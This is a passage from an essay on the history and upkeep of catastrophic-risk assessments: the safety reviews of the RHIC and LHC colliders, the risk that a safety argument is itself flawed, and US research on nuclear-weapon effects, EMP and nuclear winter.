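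For that to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest, the stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make one. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Strangelets are cold and dense, and a collision is extremely hot, so making one there is like making an ice cube in a furnace. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* estimates the probability. Data from earlier machines suggested that each extra proton or neutron in a clump makes it about 50 times less likely to form, and each strange quark about 5 times less likely. A dangerous strangelet with 20 units of mass needs 22 strange quarks. Starting from a pair of particles, which forms easily, the chance per collision is about (1/50)¹⁸ × (1/5)²², or 10⁻⁴⁶. For the roughly 2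 × 10¹¹ gold collisions expected in RHIC's lifetime, the total chance is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

This estimate is only as reliable as the theory behind it, so the physicists looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

### What the Moon can prove

Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any machine can supply. They have been colliding with one another, and with planets and stars, for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a catastrophe, the argument goes, they would already have caused one.

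The argument is strongest for the vacuum. Piet Hut and Martin Rees made it in 1983, when RHIC was only a proposal. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions of iron nuclei had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us by now. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹, so the chance that it would be the first to upset the vacuum is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The argument has a logical gap, because nobody could observe a universe in which the change had already reached them. Evidence from distant stars does not have this gap, because astronomers would survive to see a star explode.

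The four physicists used the Moon to assess the risk from strangelets. It has no atmosphere, so heavy nuclei from space strike its soil directly. Over five billion years, iron nuclei have hit iron there about 10²⁸ times with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator, the AGS. That is about 50 million billion times as many collisions as RHIC would produce, and they have not turned the Moon into strange matter.

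The comparison is not exact, however. Two nuclei in RHIC meet head-on, so whatever they make can come out almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, and its products fly on into soil that would tear a strangelet apart. The physicists reduced the Moon's count by a factor of up to ten million to allow for this. They also had to decide which lunar collisions resembled RHIC's. Gold is very rare in cosmic rays, and few of them carry the equivalent of RHIC's full energy. The resulting bounds on the chance of a catastrophe over ten years therefore depend heavily on what counts as a fair match:

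| Lunar collisions used for comparison | First version, 1999 | Revised version, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the AGS's energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at the AGS's energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | no bound | no bound |

Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, physicists at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, considered gold nuclei colliding in the space between the stars. They argued that any strangelets produced would drift into clouds that later become stars and would eventually make those stars explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, so the physicists put the risk from RHIC at no more than 1 in 50 million.

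This argument also has a loophole. A strangelet that lived for more than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than a million years could do damage at RHIC yet decay harmlessly in space. Jaffe and colleagues called that possibility contrived, but conceded that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory bound. Every such bound fails if one assumes the worst at each step. They thought this mattered little, because the case for safety rested on the physics of strangelets, and a flaw in the lunar argument does not make a strangelet easier to produce.

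### A comfortable margin

In the first version of their review, the four physicists wrote that the bounds in the second and third rows of the table left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent, the Cambridge physicist who searched for LA-602, objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 bound on the risk of destroying the Earth.

Because this is only an upper bound, the true risk may be zero, and Kent thought it was if current theory is right. But anyone who offers the bound alone as sufficient reassurance has to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk equals the bound, and nobody would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth to collect data on quarks.

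In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed how such able people had come to write the sentence. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, then, on the physicists' assumptions, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have come to rest on the Moon. The chance that the Moon would have escaped them all is *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. They may have supposed that a smaller risk at RHIC would leave this chance almost as small. But the expected number of strangelets is in the exponent. If the risk at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon is one, and the Moon survives with probability *e*⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival is not surprising. To rule out a risk with 95% confidence, the expected number has to be about three, so the bound should be about 3 in 10,000.

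The four physicists revised their paper in May 2000. They removed the word "comfortable", said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, and thanked Kent for his correspondence. The bounds also became ten times stronger, because the revision took into account that any strangelets produced at RHIC would have to survive slowing down too. The first version had left that out to be cautious.

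Dar and his colleagues made a similar slip. Their bound allowed up to a 1 in 500 million chance of disaster per year of operation, but they concluded that RHIC would be safe for 500 million years. Johnson compares this to calling a house safe for a century because it stands where a flood comes once in a hundred years.

Kent also asked what bound would be good enough. He multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get the number of expected deaths it allowed. The CERN physicists' bound of 1 in 50 million allowed 120, and the revised lunar bound of 1 in 100,000 allowed 60,000. Nobody would have licensed RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. British rules on nuclear waste at the time allowed at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying that standard consistently to everyone alive would require a risk well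 below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and lower still if future generations count. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". Others at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk with that of a large asteroid strike, which nobody can avoid entirely. Kent replied that this natural risk did not justify imposing an avoidable one on others.

He was plainly right about the word "comfortable", and the authors accepted this. His standard of 10⁻¹⁵ is harder to defend, because it ignores any benefit from the research and, as the last part of this section explains, no argument on paper could meet it.

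Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again based on the second. In April 2003, almost three years after the revision, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original. A mistake in Kent's own paper went uncorrected for even longer. The published version gave the weakest bound as 1 in 5,000. Johnson, a law professor, repeated that figure in 2009 but later tried to derive it from the physicists' numbers and could not. Johnson wrote to Kent, who corrected it to 1 in 10,000 in 2015. An outsider could find the mistake because the physicists had published every step of the calculation.

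### The same review for a different machine

The 1999 review described the machine it covered in some detail, and by 2014 Brookhaven was running something rather different:

| | Assumed in 1999 | Later operation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of programme | 10 years, about six months a year | 15th year in 2014 |
| Nuclei | Gold | Also copper and uranium |
| Energy per proton or neutron | 100 GeV (billion electron-volts) | Also lower, with three weeks at 7.3 GeV planned for 2014 |
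| Rate of collisions | Design value, for about 2 × 10¹¹ in all | 18 times the design value in 2014 |

In February 2014 Johnson and Michael Baram, another law professor, called for a new assessment in the International Business Times. Congress had just ordered a nine-member commission to study whether the national laboratories were worth their cost, and they wanted it to examine this risk too. They also wanted independent reviewers. The federal judge Richard Posner had pointed out that all four people who wrote the 1999 review either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted its data. Zyga (2014), in *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?*, reports that Johnson thought the old assessment was "woefully outdated" but did not claim to know whether RHIC was too dangerous to run.

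The collision rate affects the bounds directly, because each bound is a chance per collision multiplied by the number of collisions. At 18 times the design rate, a single six-month season would produce nearly twice as many collisions as the reviewers expected in ten years. A bound of 1 in 100,000 for RHIC's whole life would become about 1 in 55,000 for that season alone. The strongest bound in the table would also weaken, but it starts at 1 in 50 billion and would remain very low.

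The change of nuclei looks less serious. Copper is only slightly heavier than iron, so the Moon's survival under cosmic rays is better evidence for the safety of copper collisions than of gold ones. The revised review counted all the heaviest nuclei in cosmic rays as "gold", a group that includes a small share of uranium.

The lower energy worried Johnson and Baram most, because the 1999 review had called collisions well below RHIC's design energy the most dangerous kind. The physicists' answer is that such collisions had already happened in nature and in older machines. Low-energy cosmic rays are much more common than high-energy ones, so the evidence from the Moon is strongest at the energies where theory makes strangelets least unlikely. By the reviewers' conversion, 7.3 GeV in each of two colliding beams matches about 110 GeV on a stationary target. RHIC's new energy therefore lay between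 the 11.5 GeV at which the AGS had fired gold and the 158 GeV at which CERN had fired lead. A rough extension of the reviewers' lunar formula to this energy gives a bound on the risk of about 1 in a billion for iron, even if RHIC spent its whole planned life at that energy. For gold the bound is 100,000 times weaker, though three weeks of running would produce only a small part of a lifetime's collisions.

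The older machines give weaker evidence than the Moon does. Experimenters at the AGS and CERN looked for strangelets and found none, which showed that fewer than about one collision in a billion produces a strangelet. Jaffe and colleagues warned that this could not prove RHIC safe, because a rate just under that limit would still allow about 200 strangelets in 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. They also said that somebody could have raised the question before the earlier heavy-ion experiments. They considered those experiments more likely than RHIC to make a strangelet, though still immeasurably unlikely to do so. As far as they knew, nobody had studied the question in detail.

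A new review would therefore probably have reached the same conclusion, and a few competent people could have written it in weeks. Brookhaven gave a much less thorough answer when Johnson and Baram asked about the upgrades. On 16 January 2014, a few weeks before their article came out, the laboratory's media office e-mailed them the views of two of its physicists, who said that the collisions so far had caused "no issue" and that the programme was therefore safe. But in some versions of the scenario a strangelet grows inside the Earth for years, or much longer, before anyone notices, so a decade without visible harm does little to rule those versions out. The lunar argument, which covers billions of years, would have been a far better reply.

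Johnson wrote in 2016 that there had still been no new safety assessment. *Black Holes at RHIC?*, a public page by Brookhaven National Laboratory, relies on the 1999 committee's review and adds only a rebuttal of a later claim about black holes. *TAKE FIVE for Safety* (Craner 2026), a short talk given at the laboratory on 3 February 2026, presented the same committee's conclusion and the same quotations from Jaffe and Marburger. Brookhaven would presumably have cited a newer review on the page or in the talk if it had one, so the 1999 review is very probably still the only one of RHIC.

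The laboratory had no obligation to do more. The Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, largely regulates its own research, whereas American law requires regular recertification of a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, discussed in a later section. Walter Wagner, one of the magazine's original letter writers, sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000, but neither court examined whether the risk was acceptable. The review set no date or condition for repeating it, but it stated its assumptions plainly enough that two lawyers could see when they no longer held.

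### CERN's reviews

CERN faced the same fears over its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at much higher energies than RHIC and sometimes also collides heavy nuclei. CERN had the question examined twice before the machine started in 2008. Its *Safety of the LHC* describes a 2003 study by a group of independent scientists and a 2008 update by a second group, the LHC Safety Assessment Group.

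The update drew on eight years of results from RHIC, which had found no strangelets. RHIC's measurements of how often collisions produce particles with several strange quarks also strengthened the argument that a hotter machine is less likely to produce strangelets. In 2011, after the LHC's first collisions of heavy nuclei, CERN published an addendum that checked this reasoning against the new data and confirmed it. The group had used RHIC's results to improve the LHC's assessment, but RHIC's own assessment remained unchanged.

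Black holes needed more analysis than in 1999 because, as Johnson notes, developments in string theory had undermined Wilczek's reason for ruling them out. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the ratio of 10⁻²² is no longer enough to rule them out. Theories that allow such black holes also predict that they would vanish at once, but the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if they did not.

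The Earth's survival is evidence against only some kinds of dangerous black hole. Cosmic rays have already caused about as many collisions on Earth as a million LHC programmes would. Any electrically charged black hole they made would have stopped inside the planet, which has survived. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through, but one made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Strangelets on the Moon had raised the same difficulty about speed. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. These stars have survived the same bombardment for a very long time, so black holes of this kind cannot be dangerous.

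CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, made up of outside scientists who advise CERN's governing council, reviewed and endorsed the 2008 report. The committee had 20 members, according to Gizmodo's *Could a juiced-up particle accelerator destroy the Earth?* The executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle-physics division also endorsed the report, as did particle and nuclear physicists in the German Physical Society. Giddings and Mangano's paper went through anonymous peer review at *Physical Review D*. This was much wider scrutiny than RHIC received, but most of it came from physicists, whose field depends on such machines. Kent had wanted scrutiny from experts with no stake in the experiment, and general agreement on acceptable risk before anyone built it.

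CERN probably repeated its assessment because it was about to start a new machine and the public was watching. RHIC changed through a series of upgrades and extensions, none of which had an opening day.

### A collider at 100 TeV

The next occasion may be decades away. In May 2026 CERN's council chose a 91-kilometre ring for electrons and positrons as its preferred successor to the LHC, according to heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026). A proton collider of up to 100 TeV (trillion electron-volts), about seven times the LHC's energy, could follow in the same tunnel. The electron-positron machine would start in the mid-to-late 2040s and run for about 15 years, so the proton collider probably could not start before about 2060, when few of the people who wrote the 2008 assessment will be available to explain it.

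Their successors could keep the vacuum argument almost unchanged. Hut and Rees found that protons have collided in nature at energies above 100 million TeV, a million times the energy the new machine would reach.

The black-hole argument would have to be recalculated for a 100 TeV collider. The energy a cosmic ray needs to match a collider rises with the square of the collider's energy, from about 10¹⁷ electron-volts for the LHC to 5 × 10¹⁸ for the new machine. Cosmic rays reach 10²⁰ electron-volts, but they become rarer roughly in proportion to the square of their energy. They have already subjected the Earth to the equivalent of a million LHC programmes, but this would equal only a few hundred programmes of the new machine, or fewer if it also produced collisions faster.

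A review would also have to establish what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of. If an iron nucleus has 10²⁰ electron-volts of energy, each of its 56 protons and neutrons has about 2 × 10¹⁸, less than the comparison requires. If most of these cosmic rays are iron, the evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars is much weaker. Somebody would then have to recalculate how many suitable collisions those stars have undergone, and whether the stars would stop the heavier black holes that a more powerful collider might make.

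### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these figures depend on the reasoning behind them. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who study catastrophic risk, set out what follows from that. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report normally gives only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if its argument is right. Suppose this is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is also 1 in 1,000 if it is:

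P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If better physics lowered the stated risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³⁵, the total would still be about one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw does not look pessimistic for this field. "Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors of theory, modelling and calculation, and the collider papers contain examples of such errors. Wilczek's argument against black holes relied on a theory of gravity that others later questioned, Dar and his colleagues misread their own bound, and even Kent's critique contained a wrong number. None of these mistakes overturned the conclusion that the machines were safe.

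That is why the other number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is so hard to choose. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and most mistakes about strangelets would not mean that a collider produces one. If the risk given a flaw is 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻³, the second term shrinks to 10⁻¹⁵ and the stated figure still holds. Nobody can calculate this risk from the argument, because it applies only if the argument is flawed. The formula therefore can't establish how dangerous a collider is, but it does show that a stated risk of 10⁻³⁵ deserves little more trust than one of 10⁻⁹. It also shows why Kent's standard of 10⁻¹⁵ is a problem. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the argument would need less than one chance in a trillion of being flawed, and no human reasoning is that reliable.

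A second argument helps if it can fail only for different reasons from the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The theoretical case against strangelets and the evidence from the Moon are nearly independent, but Kent pointed out that the lunar bounds also rest on theory about how strangelets form and slow down.

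The chance of a flaw also changes with time. An argument about gold nuclei at 100 GeV may be sound but not apply to uranium, or to collisions at 7.3 GeV. Each unchecked change raises the probability that the argument no longer fits the machine, even if it was correct when written. In the example above, if unchecked changes raised that probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the total risk would rise tenfold, to about 1 in 100,000, while the figure in the report remained 10⁻⁹.

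## The effects of nuclear war, studied, dropped and taken up again

American research on what nuclear weapons do to people, buildings and machines was a much larger effort than the collider reviews, which were short papers by a few physicists. It lasted half a century and had its own agency, simulators and test explosions. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, about a tenth of them to study effects. The research shrank after the Soviet Union collapsed and the Pentagon's priorities changed.

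*The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) assesses the programme's findings and what became of the programme. Michael Frankel and George Ullrich handed out Pentagon research money in the 1980s. Both are well informed, but they belong to the field whose funding they want restored.

### A programme built around blast

The research existed to serve war plans. For every pairing of a weapon with a target, planners wanted to know how likely the weapon was to destroy the target. Blast suited this purpose, because the distance at which a shock wave reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy:

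*d* = *d*₁ × ∛*Y*

Here *Y* is the energy in kilotons and *d*₁ is the distance for one kiloton. Many buildings collapse at an extra pressure of 5 pounds per square inch. A one-kiloton bomb at ground level produces that pressure out to about 700 metres. For ten kilotons the formula gives 700 metres × 2.15, or about 1.5 kilometres. Experimenters could therefore learn about large bombs from small ones, and even from ordinary explosives.

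Fire damage is hard to predict because it depends on the weather, on what buildings are made of and on what people keep in them. Fire also causes much of the damage from a nuclear explosion. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, part of an international study from the mid-1980s, attributed 35% of a bomb's energy to heat and 50% to blast. At Hiroshima, fire burned out about 13 square kilometres, reaching well beyond the zone where blast had demolished everything, and most of the dead had burns. In 1953 an American test in Nevada set a whole room alight within seconds. The Pentagon paid for several long efforts to predict fire damage, judged them all failures, and left fire out of its calculations.

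That was prudent for planners, who wanted to be sure of destroying a target and could treat any fire damage as extra. But the same figures are too low for estimating how many people a war would kill, where caution means not underestimating the damage. The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had deliberately exaggerated the danger, whereas the effects programme understated the damage, also for a sensible reason. Newcomers who inherit the programme's figures without knowing that reason will misread them.

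The Pentagon also did not use its models to find out what would happen to a country's electricity, banks or food supply. As a result, American experts are best prepared to assess an all-out exchange with Russia, where accuracy matters least. Frankel and colleagues argue that a president would hardly decide differently in such a war on hearing of 200 million casualties instead of 100 million. After a terrorist's bomb in one city, the difference between 5,000 casualties and a million would matter a great deal. But the uncertainty in that case is at least as large as the estimated damage, partly because tall buildings block and channel the blast in ways that the standard tools don't model.

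### The cuts, and the evidence for a brain drain

The Defense Nuclear Agency ran the research and spent tens of millions of dollars a year on it until the mid-1990s. In 1998 the Pentagon merged the agency, which had been renamed by then, into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had many other duties. The new agency gave up large blast experiments and kept only the most basic radiation simulators. An X-ray simulator called DECADE remained unfinished.

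Frankel and colleagues say that a "brain drain" followed, as experts retired and young scientists avoided a field with little money and no more tests. They give no head counts. They estimate that effects research took less than 0.5% of the roughly 8 trillion dollars (in 2012 prices) that the country spent on nuclear weapons up to 1996, or under about 40 billion dollars in fifty years. These budget figures are too coarse to show how many specialists were left in 2005 or 2015.

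Judging by scientists' ages, first-hand experience of nuclear testing has almost gone, regardless of funding. A scientist who was 30 at the last American atmospheric test, in 1962, would be 94 in 2026, and one who was 30 at the last American underground test, in 1992, would be 64. Competence may not have gone with that experience, since in 2018 Los Alamos National Laboratory published a simulation of a bomb's fireball, the resulting fire in a city and the effects on the world's climate.

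Written knowledge of blast also survived. The old agency's classified manual, *Capabilities of Nuclear Weapons*, passed to its successor, which updates it from time to time. The government had published much of the basic physics in a public handbook, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, which Pittock and colleagues relied on heavily.

### Electromagnetic pulse

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion had two effects that Pentagon scientists had not expected. It put out some street lights in Honolulu, almost 1,500 kilometres away, and it left electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. These electrons ruined Telstar 1, a new television satellite, within months.

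The lights failed because of an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). Gamma rays from a bomb exploding at high altitude knock electrons out of molecules in the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, which makes them radiate. The resulting pulse lasts billionths of a second and can destroy computers and switches. A slower pulse follows and drives damaging currents through long power lines. The EMP from a bomb exploding 500 kilometres above Omaha would reach the whole contiguous United States, though it would be weaker towards the edges.

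Physicists had a satisfactory theory of the electromagnetic pulse within a few years, but the test-ban treaty of 1963 stopped them from checking it in the atmosphere, and the United States had carried out only five high-altitude tests by then. For two decades the Defense Nuclear Agency instead exposed military equipment to artificial pulses, measured how much each system could withstand and worked out how to protect it. Nobody made a comparable effort for the power grid or the telephone network.

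Funding for EMP work disappeared in the 1990s, and the facility for testing whole warships closed in 1993. Meanwhile, circuits became smaller, used less power and were easier to damage, and the armed forces bought more commercial equipment that was not designed to withstand a pulse. The old measurements were still correct, but they described equipment that the forces were replacing. The assessment of Brookhaven's collider had likewise stayed the same while the machine changed. With EMP, there was good reason to think the change had raised the risk.

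Specialists inside the Pentagon complained, to little effect, until Congress took an interest. In 2001 Congress set up an outside commission to examine civilian as well as military systems. Its members included Lowell Wood, who co-wrote the 1979 paper on atmospheric ignition. Frankel was the commission's executive director and James Scouras served on its staff, so their account of its work is not impartial.

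The commission had very little to build on when it came to civilian systems. The University of Virginia and Sandia National Laboratories each estimated the economic effects of an attack for the commission, using the same starting conditions. Their results differed by a factor of ten, and nobody found a clear explanation. In its final report, delivered in January 2009, the commission warned that a pulse could cripple the grid for years and that many people would die as the services that depend on electricity failed. The largest transformers were a particular worry, because foreign manufacturers typically needed a year to supply even a few.

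The Pentagon accepted all the substantive recommendations. It adopted a classified plan, budgeted for it, resumed tests of major systems, and assigned an official and a standing scientific committee to follow the subject. By 2015, Frankel and colleagues saw little evidence that the Department of Homeland Security had done anything concrete. Ownership probably explains much of the difference, because the Pentagon could give orders about its own ships and missiles, while most of the American grid belongs to private companies. The Pentagon also had an old programme to revive, and Homeland Security had never had one.

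Congress brought the commission back in 2015, and it closed again in 2017. A temporary body can restart a neglected assessment but cannot maintain it over the long term. Frankel and colleagues expected even the Pentagon's revived work to be at risk as soon as Pentagon leaders lost interest. They also admitted that some warnings about EMP had been hype, which could reduce support for fixing real weaknesses.

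### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke that a nuclear war would produce. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated how that smoke might affect the climate. Burning cities would send up soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. The warm air rises and carries the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, while the ground below cools. For a war of 5,000 megatons, the five scientists predicted months of frost on land, which people called nuclear winter.

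Pentagon scientists had not thought of this either. In the same year as Crutzen and Birks's paper, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over Indonesia and lost power in all four engines. The Defense Nuclear Agency realised that bombers would meet similar clouds over places that missiles had already hit, and began several years of research on dust in engines. Dust that could stop a bomber was plainly the agency's business, but its programme was built around targets, and research on smoke that could starve neutral countries was harder to fit in. The Pentagon did pay for some years of research on smoke, by both believers and sceptics.

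Large studies followed, including one by the US National Research Council in 1985, the international study to which Pittock and colleagues contributed, and a United Nations study in 1988. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that such studies softened the most extreme forecasts but confirmed that a war between the superpowers would cool the planet catastrophically. Frankel and colleagues, describing the same debate, recall a consensus that too little soot would reach high altitude for nuclear winter to be a credible threat. But elsewhere they call the controversy unresolved and recommend more research, so the consensus they recall was probably limited to Pentagon scientists.

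Officials also lost interest because arsenals were shrinking. By 2007 the operational American arsenal came to no more than 1,430 megatons, and a 5,000-megaton war looked out of date. But the cooling depends on how much of the cities burns, and smaller bombs burn more area per kiloton. Pittock and colleagues put the area burned at Hiroshima at about 0.9 square kilometres per kiloton, compared with a typical 0.2 to 0.5 per kiloton for a one-megaton bomb. The 1983 paper had included an attack on cities with only 100 megatons, and predicted severe cooling from that too. Anyone who went back to its assumptions could have seen that smaller arsenals did not remove the danger.

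Concern about the ozone layer faded in a similar way. Measurements published in 1973 and 1976 showed no loss of ozone from nuclear tests, arsenals shrank, and officials stopped asking about the risk. A few scientists kept studying it and have since calculated that even a regional nuclear war could severely damage the ozone layer.

According to Ross, most scientists and policymakers turned to other subjects for nearly two decades. Then in 2007 a small group, including some of the 1983 researchers, modelled a war in which India and Pakistan explode a hundred bombs, each about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The bombs totalled 1.5 megatons, roughly a three-thousandth of the 1983 baseline, yet the group predicted harmful cooling around the world. It also found that a war with the reduced American and Russian arsenals could cool the Earth as much as the last ice age did.

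The group had less to rebuild because climate scientists had spent the interval improving their models of the atmosphere and oceans to study global warming, and those models could also simulate soot. Livermore had similarly been able to answer the ignition question quickly in 1975 because of its everyday work.

### How much soot, and how high

Published studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cause substantial cooling. They disagree about whether it would get there. A simplified version of the calculation is:

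soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square kilometre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that rises above the rain

Suppose each of the five factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all five errors push the answer in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 32. If the errors are independent, the answer is typically off by closer to a factor of five, which is still enough to make the difference between a global famine and a poor harvest.

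In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the war between India and Pakistan from the fireball onwards. When they put five million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, their climate model produced about as much cooling as the earlier studies had found. But in their simulation of the fire, most of the soot stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it, and the effect on climate was far smaller. Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel to represent a crowded South Asian city.

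Hiroshima provides evidence for both sides. The fire's heat raised a thundercloud over the city, so smoke from a burning city can climb. The cloud then produced a black, oily rain, so rain can also wash smoke out almost at once. Nobody measured how much of the smoke the rain removed. Pittock and colleagues pointed out this gap in the 1980s, and how much soot rain would remove was still a major unknown in 2025.

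Ross, a historian, attributes the disagreement to who employs the scientists. Those at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to find mild ones. He sides with the university scientists, argues that the laboratories stand to gain from an aggressive nuclear strategy, and criticises them for not working with outside colleagues, who learn of their results from conferences and journals. The pattern goes back to the 1980s, when Sagan's chief opponent was Edward Teller, who had raised the question of igniting the air in 1942. But the scientists' motives are not evidence of how much of a city would burn, and many of the university scientists also have political hopes for their results. Teller mainly argued that too much was uncertain to know how a war would alter the climate, and an independent American committee came to much the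 same view forty years later.

### The American study of 2025

Congress ordered that committee's work in the defence act for 2021, and the National Academies published the resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for it, as the report discloses at the front. One side of the dispute therefore funded the review, though Ross, a critic of the laboratories, calls the result comprehensive but circumspect.

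The committee began with classified information, which it needed to evaluate computer models of the particles that explosions and fires give off. It then reviewed the open research on every step from the choice of targets to the effects on harvests, health and trade. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It ran no models of its own and did not estimate the effects of any scenario, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. Congress had wanted to know what a nuclear war would do to the world, but the committee mainly listed the research scientists would need to do first.

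Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist today, and some assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, though it would more likely fire about half. Scientists know much less about what would burn in a modern city than in a forest. Fire models represent rubble poorly, and nobody knows whether firefighters could do anything. Predictions for the oceans depend on a single model. The National Academies therefore recommended that different teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have done for years. They did not rank their many recommendations by importance.

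### The United Nations panel

Countries without nuclear weapons pushed for the other new study. Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that scientific advisers to the treaty banning nuclear weapons recommended it in 2023. Ireland and New Zealand sponsored the resolution, according to the UN's disarmament chief (Nakamitsu, 2026, in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*), and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, Ross reports, and the United States abstained.

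The panel's 21 experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a wider mandate than the American committee had. It covers physical effects, including radiation, and social consequences, both near the explosions and worldwide, from the first days to decades later. Seven working groups examine existing papers, and the panel meets every three months, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. In November 2026, *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, described the panel's work as still in progress. The panel has no findings yet, and its report should reach the General Assembly in 2027.

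The panel's membership should help with the problem of collaboration. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos scientist whom Ross criticises by name, has a seat. But another member, Masao Tomonaga, told reporters at the launch that he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race. The panel is supposed to find out whether that is true, so governments that dislike its report will be able to quote him as evidence that a member had prejudged the question.

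### Universities as a reserve

Some of what was missing in 2025 had once existed, such as experimenters with experience of nuclear tests and a facility that could test a whole warship against EMP. Much else had never been done. Nobody had mapped the fuel in modern cities, built a reliable model of a burning city or worked out how failures would spread from the power grid to water and banking, and the Pentagon had neglected these subjects even when money was plentiful. In these areas the break in research delayed the work. It is hard to show that it did any other harm, because no war tested the estimates.

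University scientists kept studying nuclear winter when no government department wanted the subject, and without them Congress might have had no reason to order a study. Others outside government have examined neglected effects of nuclear war. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from NTI, a private group that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that even a limited war could cause food, water, power and financial systems to fail far from the explosions.

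Universities, though, are poorly equipped in some ways to keep this research going. They are strong on climate and crops, which they study anyway, but weak on burning cities, which no one ordinarily studies. They have no general access to secret information on weapons and targets. Their work on the subject can also depend on very few people. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a notice from a Stanford research centre, announced a lecture for 13 October 2026 by Brian Toon, forty-three years after he helped to write the original paper. He planned to go through uncertain steps including targets, fuel, ignition, smoke and rain.

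Academics also cannot make a government pay attention. By 2015 the Pentagon had not examined the predictions about India and Pakistan, although Frankel and colleagues thought it had the tools to do so. If officials had recorded that they were dropping the subject of nuclear winter partly because arsenals were shrinking, they would have had a clear reason to review that decision when the trend changed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and the president of the General Assembly said that the world's arsenal is expected to grow, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

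Little obliges anyone to repeat this work, apart from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a broader American law that a later section covers. Congress ordered one study, and the General Assembly ordered one report. The National Academies recommend a comparison of models in which universities and weapons laboratories would work on the same scenarios and could check each other's work. The recommendation leaves "relevant U.S. agencies" to organise the comparison, without naming one to take charge.

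## The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, 1973 to 2026

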